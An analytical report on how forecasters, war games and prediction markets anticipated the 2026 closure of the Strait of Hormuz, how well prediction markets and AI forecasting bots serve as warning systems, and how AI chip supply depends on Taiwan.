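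The second exercise was in 2022, when a task force from countries in the International Energy Agency (IEA) studied how to share out emergency oil stocks. The task force left out a closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Landon Derentz, one of its members, said this was because a closure had never happened and would have needed a response far larger than the IEA could organise. The IEA replied that it had considered a closed strait in other emergency planning, including in 2019.

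Only the first of Derentz's reasons is about probability. The second is that someone with more power should handle the problem, and this became dangerous if readers of the final plan assumed that the task force had judged a closure unlikely. If a full closure would do ten times as much harm as the disruption the planners studied, it deserved as much attention even at a tenth of the probability.

Participants in years of Pentagon war games, by contrast, told the New York Times that they had repeatedly concluded Iran would respond to a major American attack by closing the strait. "Every single time, the first thing we focused on was the strait," Ross said. They were recalling the games after the event, and players in a war game have some reason to choose the most dramatic move. Even so, the US government can hardly call a closure unforeseeable after rehearsing it for two decades.

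The games were less accurate about how Iran would close the strait. Planners mostly expected Iran to fill it with mines, which would have stopped its own tankers too. Derentz told Axios that the military and the energy planners usually did this work separately, so the people who expected a closure were not the ones estimating its effect on the oil supply.

### What American officials expected in February 2026

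Before the attack of 28 February, General Dan Caine, the top American officer, told President Trump in several briefings that an attack could prompt Iran to close the strait. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, Trump acknowledged the risk but told his team that Iran would probably give in before closing the strait, and that the American military could deal with a closure.

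Caine apparently gave no probability, so Trump could accept his warning completely and still think a closure was only 10% likely. If Caine had put the chance at 80%, or said that the war games had reached the same result every time, Trump would at least have had to disagree openly.

Cohen, Mattingly and colleagues reported for CNN, in *Trump administration underestimated Iran war's impact on Strait of Hormuz*, that top officials told lawmakers in classified briefings that they had not planned for a closure. The officials had believed a closure would hurt Iran more than the United States, and Iran's empty threats of June 2025 had strengthened that belief. The White House said it had been fully prepared, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the report "patently ridiculous".

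These accounts can be reconciled. The Pentagon had up-to-date plans for a closed strait, but the few people around the president planned the war as if they would not need them, and the analyses from the Energy and Treasury departments had little influence. This small group may also have expected the Iranian government to fall before it could act. Israel's prime minister had assured Trump that this was possible, and the raid on Caracas in January had gone well. The CIA had given Trump a better forecast, that killing Khamenei could bring other hardliners to power.

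In February, Iran's Revolutionary Guard held a live-fire exercise called "Smart Control of the Strait of Hormuz". Between the 15th and the 20th, Iran exported oil at about three times its normal rate, and insurers raised their premiums for the strait. These signs suggested that Iran expected a war, but a country that feared an attack on its oil terminals would have hurried its exports too.

### The closure and the odds

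American and Israeli aircraft killed Khamenei on 28 February. Within hours the Revolutionary Guard warned ships by radio not to enter the strait, and on 1 March the first tankers came under fire. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) reports that before the war the strait carried 16.1 million barrels a day of crude and similar oil. In March it carried 1.9 million a day, a fall of 88%. Qatar shipped no liquefied natural gas out of the Gulf until 10 May.

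The same study dates the closure from 28 February, when traffic began to collapse, but Iran officially confirmed it on 2 March. A contract with a deadline of 1 March could therefore have resolved yes or no, depending on which date was used.

Armani (2026), in *How Polymarket Priced the 2026 Iran/Hormuz Crisis*, followed the most heavily traded contract on a closure.

| Date in 2026 | Chance of closure | Event |
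|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 23% | Day before the strikes |
| 28 February | 72% | Strikes begin, radio warnings to ships |
| 4 March | 82% | Iran repeats that the strait is closed |
| 7 March | over 95% | |

Armani does not give the contract's deadline, but almost all the money was on a closure before 2027, so the 23% probably covered the rest of the year. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.59, worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would get.

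A week before the strikes, traders had put the chance of an American strike that year at 75%. If Iran would close the strait only after a strike, the 23% chance they gave a closure implies about a 31% chance that a strike would lead to one (0.23 divided by 0.75). This estimate is rough because the two prices come from different days, but it is far below the war gamers' near-certainty. Part of the gap is reasonable, because traders had to allow for another limited raid like that of June 2025, while the war gamers assumed a major attack. The price of a bet on closure then tripled in a day, once traders knew how large the attack was and that Iran was already threatening ships.

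### "It had never happened"

The Islamic Republic had existed for 47 years without closing the strait. Under Laplace's rule, that record implies about a 2% chance of a closure in the next year, which is a fair starting point for an ordinary year. But the United States had never before tried to bring down the Iranian government by force, so there were no past cases of that kind of year. With no cases, the rule gives a probability of 1 in 2, which reflects only the lack of data.

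Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who had run such war games, thought Iran responded as it did because "we were going for regime change." Iran had made its earlier threats to prevent sanctions or an attack, and carrying them out would have brought on the war it wanted to avoid, but by the evening of 28 February it was already in that war.

Technology had changed as well. Daniel Yergin, an energy historian who took part in the 2007 exercise, pointed out that it predated cheap drones. From late 2023 the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, had used drones and missiles to drive most container ships out of the Red Sea, despite American and European naval patrols. By 2026, this recent and very similar case was good reason to doubt that a navy could quickly reassure shipowners.

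### "Economic suicide"

Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in June 2025 that closing the strait would be "economic suicide" for Iran, which exported oil through it. His argument depended on a closure stopping Iran's ships too. But Iran relied mainly on drones and missiles, which it could aim at some ships and not others, and Iranian cargoes kept sailing for about six weeks until the American navy stopped them.

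Ewers and Tabatabai admit in *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy* that most specialists made a similar mistake, expecting Iran to close the strait only as a last resort because a closure would hurt its exports and annoy China. Instead Iran let chosen ships through and charged some of them tolls in Chinese currency. Ewers and Tabatabai had warned in 2020 that Iran was reducing its dependence on the strait so it could survive a closure.

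The argument was a poor guide to Iran's behaviour even after its premise came true. By September the American blockade had stopped new Iranian oil shipments from the Gulf. In early October, Hilotin reported in *Iran's oil lifeline is choking* that Iran's exports had collapsed while its neighbours' were recovering. Iran could probably have regained its exports by reopening the strait, since negotiators were discussing that exchange in September, but it was still attacking ships at the start of December. The officials had repeated France's mistake over Ukraine in 2022, because Iran's leaders were weighing lost oil sales against losing power.

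### Oil at $150 to $200

Predictions of oil at $150 or even $200 a barrel were common in the first weeks of the war, according to Axios' *How the Iran war energy crisis defied expectations*. Brent crude, the main international benchmark, cost $72 the day before the strikes, and its price for the nearest delivery month peaked at about $126 on 30 April. Some physical cargoes sold for more, but measured against that peak, the forecast of $150 overstated the rise by almost half, and the forecast of $200 implied a rise more than twice as large as the actual one.

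The IEA's members authorised the release of a record 400 million barrels from emergency stocks, and *Fueling Inflation Risks* (2026) bases its study of a possible shortage on that release. Oil flows through the strait were down by about 14.2 million barrels a day in March, so the release could replace the lost oil for 28 days. China, the largest importer, cut its purchases by around 4 million barrels a day, equal to more than a quarter of the loss. Refiners and consumers adapted more easily than analysts had assumed.

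Pipelines also carried oil around the strait. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* finds that the partial closure from 28 February to 15 August reduced oil shipments through the strait by as much as 4.2 months of total closure would have. Oil leaving by other routes reduced the Gulf's overall loss to the equivalent of 2.7 months.

Some forecasts of $200 oil may have been partly self-defeating, because governments released so much oil out of fear of such prices. A forecaster who meant "$200 if nobody reacts" may have been right, but few stated that condition. Forecasters should have included a guess at the response, since governments keep emergency stocks to use in a crisis.

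Prices also stayed down because traders repeatedly and mistakenly expected the strait to reopen soon. If they had known in April that most ships would still be staying away in August, they would probably have paid more for oil. The price was therefore a poor guide to how serious the closure was.

### The American blockade of Iran

The United States blockaded Iranian ports from 13 April to 18 June and again from 14 July. Forecasts of this from before the war are hard to find. Most analysts expected a closure of the strait that would also stop Iran's own tankers, leaving the United States nothing to blockade. A blockade became a more obvious option in March, when Iranian oil kept passing through the strait after Iran had closed it to others, but Trump was still demanding passage for all ships.

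Talks in Islamabad failed on 12 April. Trump announced the blockade the same day, and it began the next day. The Americans needed no visible build-up because more than a dozen warships were already in the region for the war, so the failure of the talks was a better warning than ship movements.

The second blockade was easier to predict. The United States and Iran had signed an agreement in June to end the war, but Iran struck several ships in early July and the truce collapsed on the 8th. The United States had already imposed one blockade, and its ships were still nearby. A forecaster who gave a second blockade a good chance that week would have been five or six days ahead of it.

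Forecasters underestimated how long the first blockade would last. *Impact of Iran's Strait Closure on US Blockade Policies and Market Expectations* (Miller, 2026) reported that on 19 April traders saw a 78% chance that Trump would announce its end by 31 May, down from 90% the day before. Eleven days later they put the chance at 43.5%, according to *Analyzing the Impact of Iran's Strait Closure on U.S. Policy* (Miller, 2026). Trump authorised the blockade's end on 14 June, two weeks after the deadline. An analyst in Washington had warned that Iran's oil wells might suffer permanent damage if the blockade went on past 26 April, but Iran held on to the strait for another seven weeks.

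American officials said in August that they could keep up the second blockade indefinitely (Saul, Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran*). This has been accurate so far, though they were describing their own plans.

### Forecasts of reopening

Admiral Brad Cooper, who later took charge of American forces in the region, told senators in June 2025 that the military could deal with a mined strait in "weeks and months". On 12 March 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, thought it "quite likely" that the navy would be escorting tankers by the end of the month. The navy began an escort mission on 4 May, and Trump suspended it two days later.

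Traders' forecasts were more accurate at some times than at others. The figures below come from Armani, from a March post on the economics blog Econbrowser, *Probability of 2 Qtr Negative Growth in 2026 at Post-Strike High*, and from Blockchain News' *Iran re-closes Hormuz as Polymarket Yes odds tick up to 2.55%*. None of the reopenings they cover happened by the deadline.

| Date of forecast | Question | Chance | Brier score |
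|---|---|---|---|
| March | Strait open at the end of April | 37% | 0.14 |
| 17 April | Traffic back to normal by 31 May | 77% | 0.59 |
| 14 May | Traffic back to normal by 31 May | 8% | 0.01 |
| Late June | Traffic back to normal by 30 June | 5.5% | 0.003 |
| Late June | Traffic back to normal by 31 July | 39.5% | 0.16 |

Traders gave the 77% probability on the day Iran declared the strait "fully open". Iran closed it again the next day because the United States would not lift its blockade. Even if the strait had stayed open, traffic could have returned to normal within six weeks only if insurers restored cover, crews agreed to sail and somebody cleared the mines. Traders had apparently treated Iran's declaration as the reopening itself. On the eve of the war, they had also given only a 23% chance to what then happened.

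These five forecasts all concern one crisis, so they are not independent tests. American officials have been similarly optimistic, though, and longer-range forecasts have since become gloomier. In *Strait of Hormuz Reopening Odds*, Econbrowser complained that the odds on Kalshi, another prediction market, kept jumping, and predicted a reopening in April 2027. In *Hormuz reopening no longer hinges on a US-Iran deal* (2026), published on 1 October, the shipping data company Kpler no longer expected a full reopening within six months.

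Diplomats were too hopeful as well. According to *Iran and Oman plan for temporary Hormuz corridor* (Ehab and Choukeir, 2026), Oman's foreign minister hoped on 26 August to announce a temporary corridor soon. A month later, *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (MarineLink, 2026) still described the route as blocked. At that point Trump thought a deal could come after the congressional elections of 3 November. He gave no deadline, so his prediction can't be scored, but Qatar was still trying to restart the talks three weeks after the elections.

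### The strait in December 2026

Large quantities of oil now leave the Gulf without a deal. The Associated Press's *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast* (2026) describes tankers crossing at night along the coast of Oman under American protection, with their transponders and the crews' phones switched off. They transfer their cargo to other tankers in safer water, then return for more. About two-thirds of the region's oil exports leave through the strait and the rest by pipeline.

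Whether the strait is closed depends on the measure. The first two figures below are based on the Associated Press account, and the last is based on Schuler (2026), *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles*.

| Measure, November 2026 | Share of the prewar level |
|---|---|
| Crude exports from the Gulf by all routes | about 80% |
| Crude through the strait | a little over half |
| Ships through the strait | about 35% |

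The number of ships passing through the strait and the amount of oil getting through began to diverge in the summer. In August, estimates of the oil getting through ranged from 6 million to 10 million barrels a day, according to *The Iran war could last 'deep into 2027'* (Ma, 2026). A question about whether Iran "severely restricts" traffic would probably still resolve as Yes based on the number of ships, but someone who cared about the oil supply could reasonably call the strait half open. Dan Alamariu, a strategist quoted in the article, argued that the oil getting through would prolong the war by making a settlement less urgent for both sides, and his forecast has held up so far.

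The recovery could easily reverse. Gulf crude exports almost returned to normal in October but fell in November, partly because Iran stepped up its attacks. Since the war began, 26 seafarers have died. On 24 November, Euronews' *Iran orders Hormuz shut 'further' as Qatar seeks to revive peace talks* (2026) reported Iran's claim that three tankers under American escort had hit mines. Maritime authorities had not confirmed the claim. Early the following week, Iran reported that five more tankers had hit mines, but Brent was only $96.30 on 2 December, according to Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026). Analysts at the bank ING thought prices were unlikely to rise significantly and expected a growing oil surplus in 2027.

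## Prediction markets and AI forecasters as warning systems, 2022–2026

The day before the attack on Iran, traders put the chance that the Strait of Hormuz would close at 23%. Many people now read such prices as warnings. Rao (2026) observes in *Revenge of the Experts* that journalists often ask academics whether a crisis will turn violent, but prediction markets increasingly provide an estimate first. Dow Jones announced in January 2026 that it would show Polymarket's odds in its publications, including The Wall Street Journal. An article in the US Army's intelligence bulletin proposed using such odds as leading indicators of security threats.

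Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether it is wise to use forecasting platforms as warning systems. One found that the platforms were very well calibrated. The other found that, a day before new developments in wars and diplomacy, Polymarket's traders had considered only about half of them likely.

### How calibrated prices can miss half the events

Michael Gilead, a psychologist at Tel Aviv University, led the first study, which appeared in PNAS. His team checked 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). The forecasts cover ten years and twelve subjects. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes the main result, that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. This was already true a quarter of the way through a contract's life.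 The study's preprint, *The knowability of the future*, concluded that the future may be "statistically knowable" earlier than people often assume.

However, the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections. NEWSru.co.il reports the direction of these biases but not their size.

Fan and colleagues identified 208 unscheduled events that had happened and were covered by Polymarket's contracts on geopolitical conflict. They then looked up the price of the most heavily traded contract on each event. A day before the event was first reported, 193 of these contracts were trading, and 109 of them (56%) were priced at 0.5 or more. By comparison, traders correctly predicted all 51 central-bank decisions in the study a day ahead.

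| Type of event | Number | Median price one day before |
|---|---|---|
| Talks, meetings and calls | 61 | 0.97 |
| Sanctions and diplomatic measures | 18 | 0.76 |
| Ceasefires | 22 | 0.32 |
| Military strikes | 49 | 0.32 |

These four types make up 150 of the 208 events, so most of the events were not invasions.

The two findings are compatible because the first study measured calibration and the second measured recall. Suppose traders price 1,000 contracts like this:

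| Price | Contracts | Events that happen |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 40 |
| 30% | 150 | 45 |
| 80% | 50 | 40 |

The calibration is perfect, yet 85 of the 125 events came from contracts priced below 50%, so recall is only 32%. The median price of the events that happened is 30%, close to the 32% median for real military strikes, so the real median is not evidence that traders underrate strikes.

Traders could overestimate the risk of conflict and still give most of the events that happened a probability below 50%. If only 4%, 24% and 70% of these contracts paid out, every price would be too high, but 68 of the 103 events would still have come from contracts below 50%. Adding 20 points to every price for a strike in response to the second study would probably make the forecasts worse.

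*Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker 2026) argues that calibration is a poor standard by itself. In sports without draws, a market that gave every team a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated but useless for predicting winners. Traders who priced all 1,000 contracts above at 12.5% would also be perfectly calibrated, but their prices would give no warning of any particular event. Their Brier score would be 0.109, compared with 0.078 for the traders in the table, because the Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. Decker found that markets on geopolitics scored better than ViEWS, the forecasting system from Uppsala and Oslo. That is encouraging, but ViEWS was built to forecast monthly deaths rather than to answer the questions that traders bet on.

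Interest rates may partly explain why prediction markets overprice conflict. Someone who is sure that a war won't start this year can buy a No share at 95 cents and earn 5 cents, or about 5%, after a year. If a savings account pays nearly as much, few people will buy the share, and a Yes share can stay at 5 cents even if the true chance of war is close to zero. Interest rates can't explain a bias on Metaculus, where nobody bets money.

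In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) found a related bias in 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, where prices on political questions were too close to 50%. On Polymarket, a reader could correct this on average by multiplying the logarithm of the odds by about 1.3, which turns 32% into 27% and 10% into about 5%. Le had no separate category for conflict, so applying the correction to strikes is a guess. The correction would also lower some estimates below the level at which a government takes precautions, as the superforecasters' formula did.

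Prediction markets also can't give warning of an event until someone opens a contract on it. For 76 of the 208 events, the contract opened less than a week beforehand. Of the 132 contracts trading a week ahead, 43% were priced at 0.5 or more. That is about 57 events, or only 27% of all 208. The forecasting tournament had the same problem in 2014, when its organisers didn't ask about Russian troops in Ukraine until after the seizure of Crimea had begun.

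### Whether and when: the strike on Iran

Polymarket listed contracts on an American strike on Iran with 63 deadlines in 2026. A week before the strike of 28 February, the price was 0.20 for a strike by that date and 0.75 for one by 31 December. These prices implied a 0.27 chance that a strike, if it came by the end of the year, would come by 28 February.

The forecast of 0.27 for the date can be compared with that of someone who also thought a strike was 75% likely that year but had no idea when. Spread evenly over the 314 days left, that risk comes to 0.44% a day, or about 3.5% for the eight days up to the end of February. Traders gave several times that, so they had some idea that the strike would come soon.

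They had thought so before, however.

| Date in 2026 | Deadline | Price | Strike by the deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January | 31 January | 0.78 | No |
| 30 January | 28 February | about 0.6 | Yes |
| 21 February | 28 February | 0.20 | Yes |
| 27 February | 28 February | 0.07 | Yes |

The odds fell in the last week mostly because less time was left. A 20% chance over eight days is about 2.8% a day, and a 7% chance over two days is about 3.6% a day, so the implied daily chance rose slightly. Traders made larger mistakes earlier, when they expected a strike in January and then lost confidence that one would happen by the end of February.

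Walberg (2026) recalls in *The Battlefield is the Next Betting Market* that much of the world stayed up that night refreshing their screens and waiting for the attack to begin, whereas the strikes of June 2025 had caught many people off guard. A day earlier, a bet on a strike by the end of the 28th had cost only 7 cents, so people can be sure that an attack is coming and still be very unsure that it will come on a given night.

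Fan and colleagues compared traders' forecasts with a reference forecast like the evenly spread one above. They used 282 ladders, counting each once for every day it traded, for a total of 12,573 "ladder-days". They measured the information in prices in bits. A forecaster gains one bit by doubling the probability given to the outcome that occurs. On an average ladder-day, prices added 0.25 bits to the base rate about whether the event would happen and 0.04 bits to the even spread about when. Only about one eighth of the information therefore concerned timing.

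The true share could be zero, because the timing figure has a wide margin of error. Of the timing information, 96% came from days when traders already thought the event at least 50% likely. When they thought it less than 20% likely, they predicted the date less accurately than if they had spread the probability evenly over the possible dates. For 42 events, the ladder included a deadline priced at 0.5 or more the day before the event. The first such deadline, which the researchers took as the predicted date, fell a median of 18 days after the event.

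Misjudged dates explain part of the poor recall. When markets for several deadlines were trading the day before an event, the median price was 0.43 for the nearest deadline and 0.72 for the farthest. Even after the researchers adjusted for deadlines and trading volume, talks and calls were still priced 0.37 higher than strikes. Governments often announce meetings in advance, while attackers usually have good reason to keep strikes secret.

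### Warnings for the next seven days

Fan and colleagues also tested warnings that an event would happen within a week. The better method uses the prices of contracts at all the deadlines to estimate the risk for the next seven days alone. The obvious alternative is to use the price of the first contract that runs for at least seven days, but if that contract runs for a month, its price also includes the risk in the other three weeks. An event followed within a week on 494 of the ladder-days, or 3.9%.

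| Method, warning at 50% or more | Warnings (approximate) | Precision | Recall | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single contract | 890 | 24.1% | 43.5% | 0.062 |
| Whole ladder | 210 | 44.5% | 18.8% | 0.033 |
| Always 3.9% | none | | 0% | 0.038 |

Treating the single contract's price as the probability of an event that week would have scored worse than always forecasting the base rate of 3.9%. The whole ladder of contracts scored only about 13% better than the base rate and gave no warning of four in five events.

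When the researchers lowered the threshold until the ladder caught half of the events, 26.5% of its warnings came true. By the earlier reasoning about precautions, such a warning justifies any measure that does less than about a quarter of the harm it would prevent. Sending a few ships out of port would easily qualify, but calling up an army at every warning might not.

Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* argues that prediction markets are most useful for monitoring risks, such as a Pakistani strike on India by Friday. Few other public sources estimate the probability of such an event and update it hourly, but traders are worst at predicting whether it will happen by a given date.

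Some of these results rest on less data than they seem to. The 338 ladders in the study concern only 45 conflicts or other storylines, and a single strike can count on seven days in a row and in more than one ladder. The researchers had an AI agent search the web for the first report of each event and kept only the events whose searches agreed to within six hours. The share of events priced at 0.5 or more rose from 56% a day before the first report to 64% six hours before and 78% one minute before. Some of that late rise may come from earlier reports that the searches missed. All the prices come from one platform.

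### Venezuela, Iran and inside knowledge

Insiders could also produce a late rise. Before American forces seized Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, a newly opened Polymarket account had bet about $32,000 that he would lose power by the end of the month. It made more than $400,000. The account had paid about 7 cents a share, so others watching the market would have seen roughly a 7% chance. If its owner knew about the raid, that knowledge had hardly affected the price.

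The same suspicion arose over Iran. Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir describe reports that six new accounts earned about $1.2 million in the hours before the strike, mostly by betting on the 28 February deadline. Overton and Pan found a major spike in bets on the war about an hour before it began (*Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, 2026).

Traders can win long-shot bets on military action without leaked information. At a fair price of 7 cents, 7 in every 100 bets win, and investigators who start from the winners won't see the 93 that lose. Traders can also watch tanker aircraft on public flight trackers to look for signs of an attack. Criminal cases are better evidence of leaks, because prosecutors can find out who the trader was and what they had been told. Israel has charged a military reservist over bets on its operations, according to Improve the News'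 *Israeli Reservist Charged for Betting on Military Operations*.

Insider trading should make prices more accurate, and some economists defend it for that reason, but it gives very late warning. An hour is enough time to move people into shelters or get some aircraft off the ground, but not to call up reserves or negotiate.

Insider betting could also warn the target of an attack. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, describes such bets as broadcasting secrets to the world, and *Polymarket is Making Wars More Dangerous* points out that foreign spy services could watch the betting instead of recruiting agents. Any government that plans secret attacks therefore has a strong reason to stop its own people from betting. If it succeeds, the market loses its best-informed traders, and a steady price becomes weaker evidence that no attack is coming.

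A sudden surge is weaker evidence of a coming strike if surges often happen for other reasons. Suppose a strike has a 1% chance on a given day, insiders cause a visible surge before half of all strikes, and rumours cause a similar surge on 2% of other days. A surge would then raise the estimated chance of a strike to about 20%, while a day without one would lower it only to about 0.5%.

Fan and colleagues tested whether net buying by new accounts, by the largest accounts or by accounts with a record of good timing helped to predict an event within one or three days. None improved on the current price. However, they took readings only once a day, at midnight Greenwich time, so they would usually have missed a surge in the last hour before an event.

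A government could also trade to mislead, selling contracts on an attack to keep their price low or buying them to frighten an opponent. Decker gives some reason to think this would be difficult. When traders won money on one market, they put much of it into others they already followed, and the extra money didn't change prices there in the short run. This suggests that other traders soon correct a price that uninformed money has moved. But they need a good idea of the right price to do that, and they may not have one before a secret attack.

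People with large bets can also pressure those whose reports determine who gets paid. FlowingData's *Threats from prediction market gamblers* (2026) recounts that gamblers who stood to lose money threatened to kill Emanuel Fabian of the Times of Israel after he reported a missile strike in Israel. One wrote that if Fabian made them lose $900,000, they would spend at least that much to "finish" him. If such threats work, a contract may pay out on a false report, and later accuracy studies would be based on the wrong outcome.

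### AI forecasters against crowds and professionals

AI systems also produce public forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, explains that most of them are ordinary frontier models inside a program that guides them through a long research process, with search tools and advice on dividing up the work. The founder of one startup told him that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months.

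That record shows that an AI can beat market prices by a wide margin. But it is little evidence that an AI can predict war, because multiplying money nearly 60,000 times in seven months takes a long series of bets that settle quickly, and invasions are far too rare for that.

Metaculus tournaments give a broader comparison, between a team of the site's best AI bots and a team of professional forecasters. A score of zero in the table would mean that the two teams did equally well. The figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, published 1 December 2026).

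| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap between the bot and professional teams closed within about a year. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the summer's about 93% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but professionals held only six of the top ten places in the summer, down from nine the season before.

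Other contests had similar results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). On 20 August a bot led the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He has since changed his mind, though he now works with an AI forecasting company.

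*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches news reports, makes several forecasts of the same event and has a supervising agent reconcile them. The system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the market price on heavily traded questions. An average of the system's forecast and the market price beat the market price alone, so the system's forecasts must have contained information that the price did not. Given how far the Metaculus bots improved in the following year, a current system would probably do better.

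These scores cover many subjects, so an even score overall is compatible with a large lead or deficit on questions about war. Testing an AI on past invasions is also difficult. A current model's training data covers Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so asking it to forecast February 2022 tests its memory. Researchers can use only events that happen after a model's training, and a year may pass without an invasion to score.

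AI could still help forecast conflict because it can read local news and government statements in dozens of languages and revise thousands of forecasts every hour. It could also forecast events on which nobody has opened a market. This would have covered those of the 208 events whose contracts opened only at the last minute, and perhaps Crimea. But an AI that reads only public sources can't see a leader's private intentions any better than a person can, so Gartzke's argument about hidden information applies to both.

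More elaborate methods don't always help either. Fan and colleagues trained a statistical model on the prices and other features of ladders from other conflicts, but its seven-day warnings were worse than those from reading the ladder directly. The model was far simpler than a language model, but it too had to learn from a small number of conflicts that may not resemble the next one.

### When many AI forecasters make the same mistake

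Averaging many forecasts improves accuracy because individual errors partly cancel out, but errors that all the forecasters share remain. If every forecaster's errors are equally large and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of r, then averaging n forecasts reduces error only as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 forecasters | Worth of 274 forecasters |
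|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 274 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A team of all 274 bots in Metaculus's summer tournament scored −12.08 against the professionals, much worse than the best ten. The low score is mainly a sign that many of the bots were weak, and it doesn't show how closely their errors matched. But bots that are built on the same few frontier models and read the same news are likely to share many of their errors.

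For invasions, those shared errors may come from expert writing in the models' training data. Before 2022, much published analysis argued that invading Ukraine would be a mistake for Russia. Before 2026, most specialists wrote that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz only as a last resort. A model trained on such writing could learn the specialists' assumptions along with their facts, and every forecaster built on it would then repeat those assumptions.

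Human analysts also share assumptions, as American agencies did before the Korean War began in 1950. But in 2022 the American and French governments disagreed about whether the Russian troops near Ukraine would invade, and allies who heard both assessments at least knew that the question was open. If both governments had relied on the same AI model, they might have agreed on a wrong forecast, and nobody would have had a reason to check it.

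Agreement among models can also mislead anyone who combines forecasts with the superforecasters' formula, which makes a shared forecast more extreme. Ten copies of one model that all give a 10% forecast provide no more evidence than one copy.

Markets may become a weaker check on AI forecasts. The average that beat the market in 2025 did so because the AI system and the traders made partly different mistakes. As AI systems do more of the trading, and other AI systems read the resulting prices before they forecast, markets and AI forecasts will share more mistakes. If a ministry then sees 5% on Polymarket and 5% from its own AI, the two forecasts may not be independent.

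## Using these forecasts in plans for AI

AI developers get most of their advanced chips from factories in Taiwan, so anyone who forecasts how fast AI will progress also makes an assumption about war there, often without stating it. War can also put data centres out of action, as the fighting in the Gulf did in 2026. Some plans for AI need a good estimate of these risks, but many would stay the same whether the yearly chance of an attack on Taiwan was 2% or 5%.

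### How much AI depends on Taiwan

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies, such as Nvidia, design. The most quoted figure for Taiwan's share of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips is 92%, which is for 2019. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) stated that TSMC made all advanced AI chips. TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, so Taiwan's share is probably a little lower now.

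Taiwan exported $574.3 billion of goods from January to August 2026, up 44.2% on a year earlier (Chatterjee, 2026, *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?*). Data-processing machines, which include AI servers, made up 33.5% of those exports, or about $24 billion a month. A blockade that stopped all of Taiwan's trade would hold up roughly that much equipment every month.

The main way to insure against losing Taiwan's chip factories is to build others elsewhere. Pacific Forum (2025), a research institute in Hawaii, put the cost of TSMC's Arizona plant at $65 billion. Most of that is ordinary investment, because the plant also sells chips. The insurance costs only the extra TSMC pays to make them in Arizona instead of Taiwan. TechPowerUp's *TSMC Arizona Operations Only 10% More Expensive Than Taiwanese Fab Operations* (2025) reports an estimate that the difference in running costs is small.

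Chip plants outside Taiwan would replace less of its output than their size suggests. Domino Theory's *Trump is trying to force a revival of chip manufacturing* explains that TSMC has to experiment a great deal before it can mass-produce a new kind of chip, and that this experimenting is cheapest in Taiwan, where engineers can reach any plant by high-speed rail within hours. TSMC therefore makes its newest chips in Taiwan before it makes them in Arizona. In 2025, it still sent the AI chips it made in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins them to their memory. Even Samsung's and Intel's factories use materials and parts from Taiwan that would take years to replace.

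TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, dismissed efforts to build rival clusters in Arizona and South Korea (Chen, 2026, *TSMC chairman dismisses rival cluster pushes, says Taiwan's supply chain remains unmatched*). David Feith, a former White House official, called Taiwan's role in AI irreplaceable for the foreseeable future (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). Both had reasons to stress Taiwan's importance, since Wei runs its largest company and Feith was arguing for stronger defences. But neither claim is obviously wrong, because copying a plant takes a long time.

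Projections of how much computing power AI developers will have usually extend recent growth and leave out war. This hardly affects the central estimate, but it makes the range too narrow. A 90% range should leave only a 5% chance that the true figure falls below it. If the chance of an attack within five years is 10%, and an attack would cut supply drastically, the bottom of the range should be the amount of computing power developers would have after an attack.

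The size of the cut depends on how quickly others could replace TSMC. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, cites an estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up. If the world's stock of AI computing power were tripling every year and an attack stopped all new deliveries for 20 months, developers would be left with the chips they already had, or about a sixth of the computing power they had expected by then. The actual loss would be smaller because some plants elsewhere would keep working.

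### What the Gulf war did to data centres and chip supplies

On 1 March 2026, the day after the first American and Israeli strikes, Iran sent drones against American data centres in the Gulf. More than six months later, Amazon's damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to MSN's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). Amazon had told its customers to move their data elsewhere and had given no date for finishing repairs.

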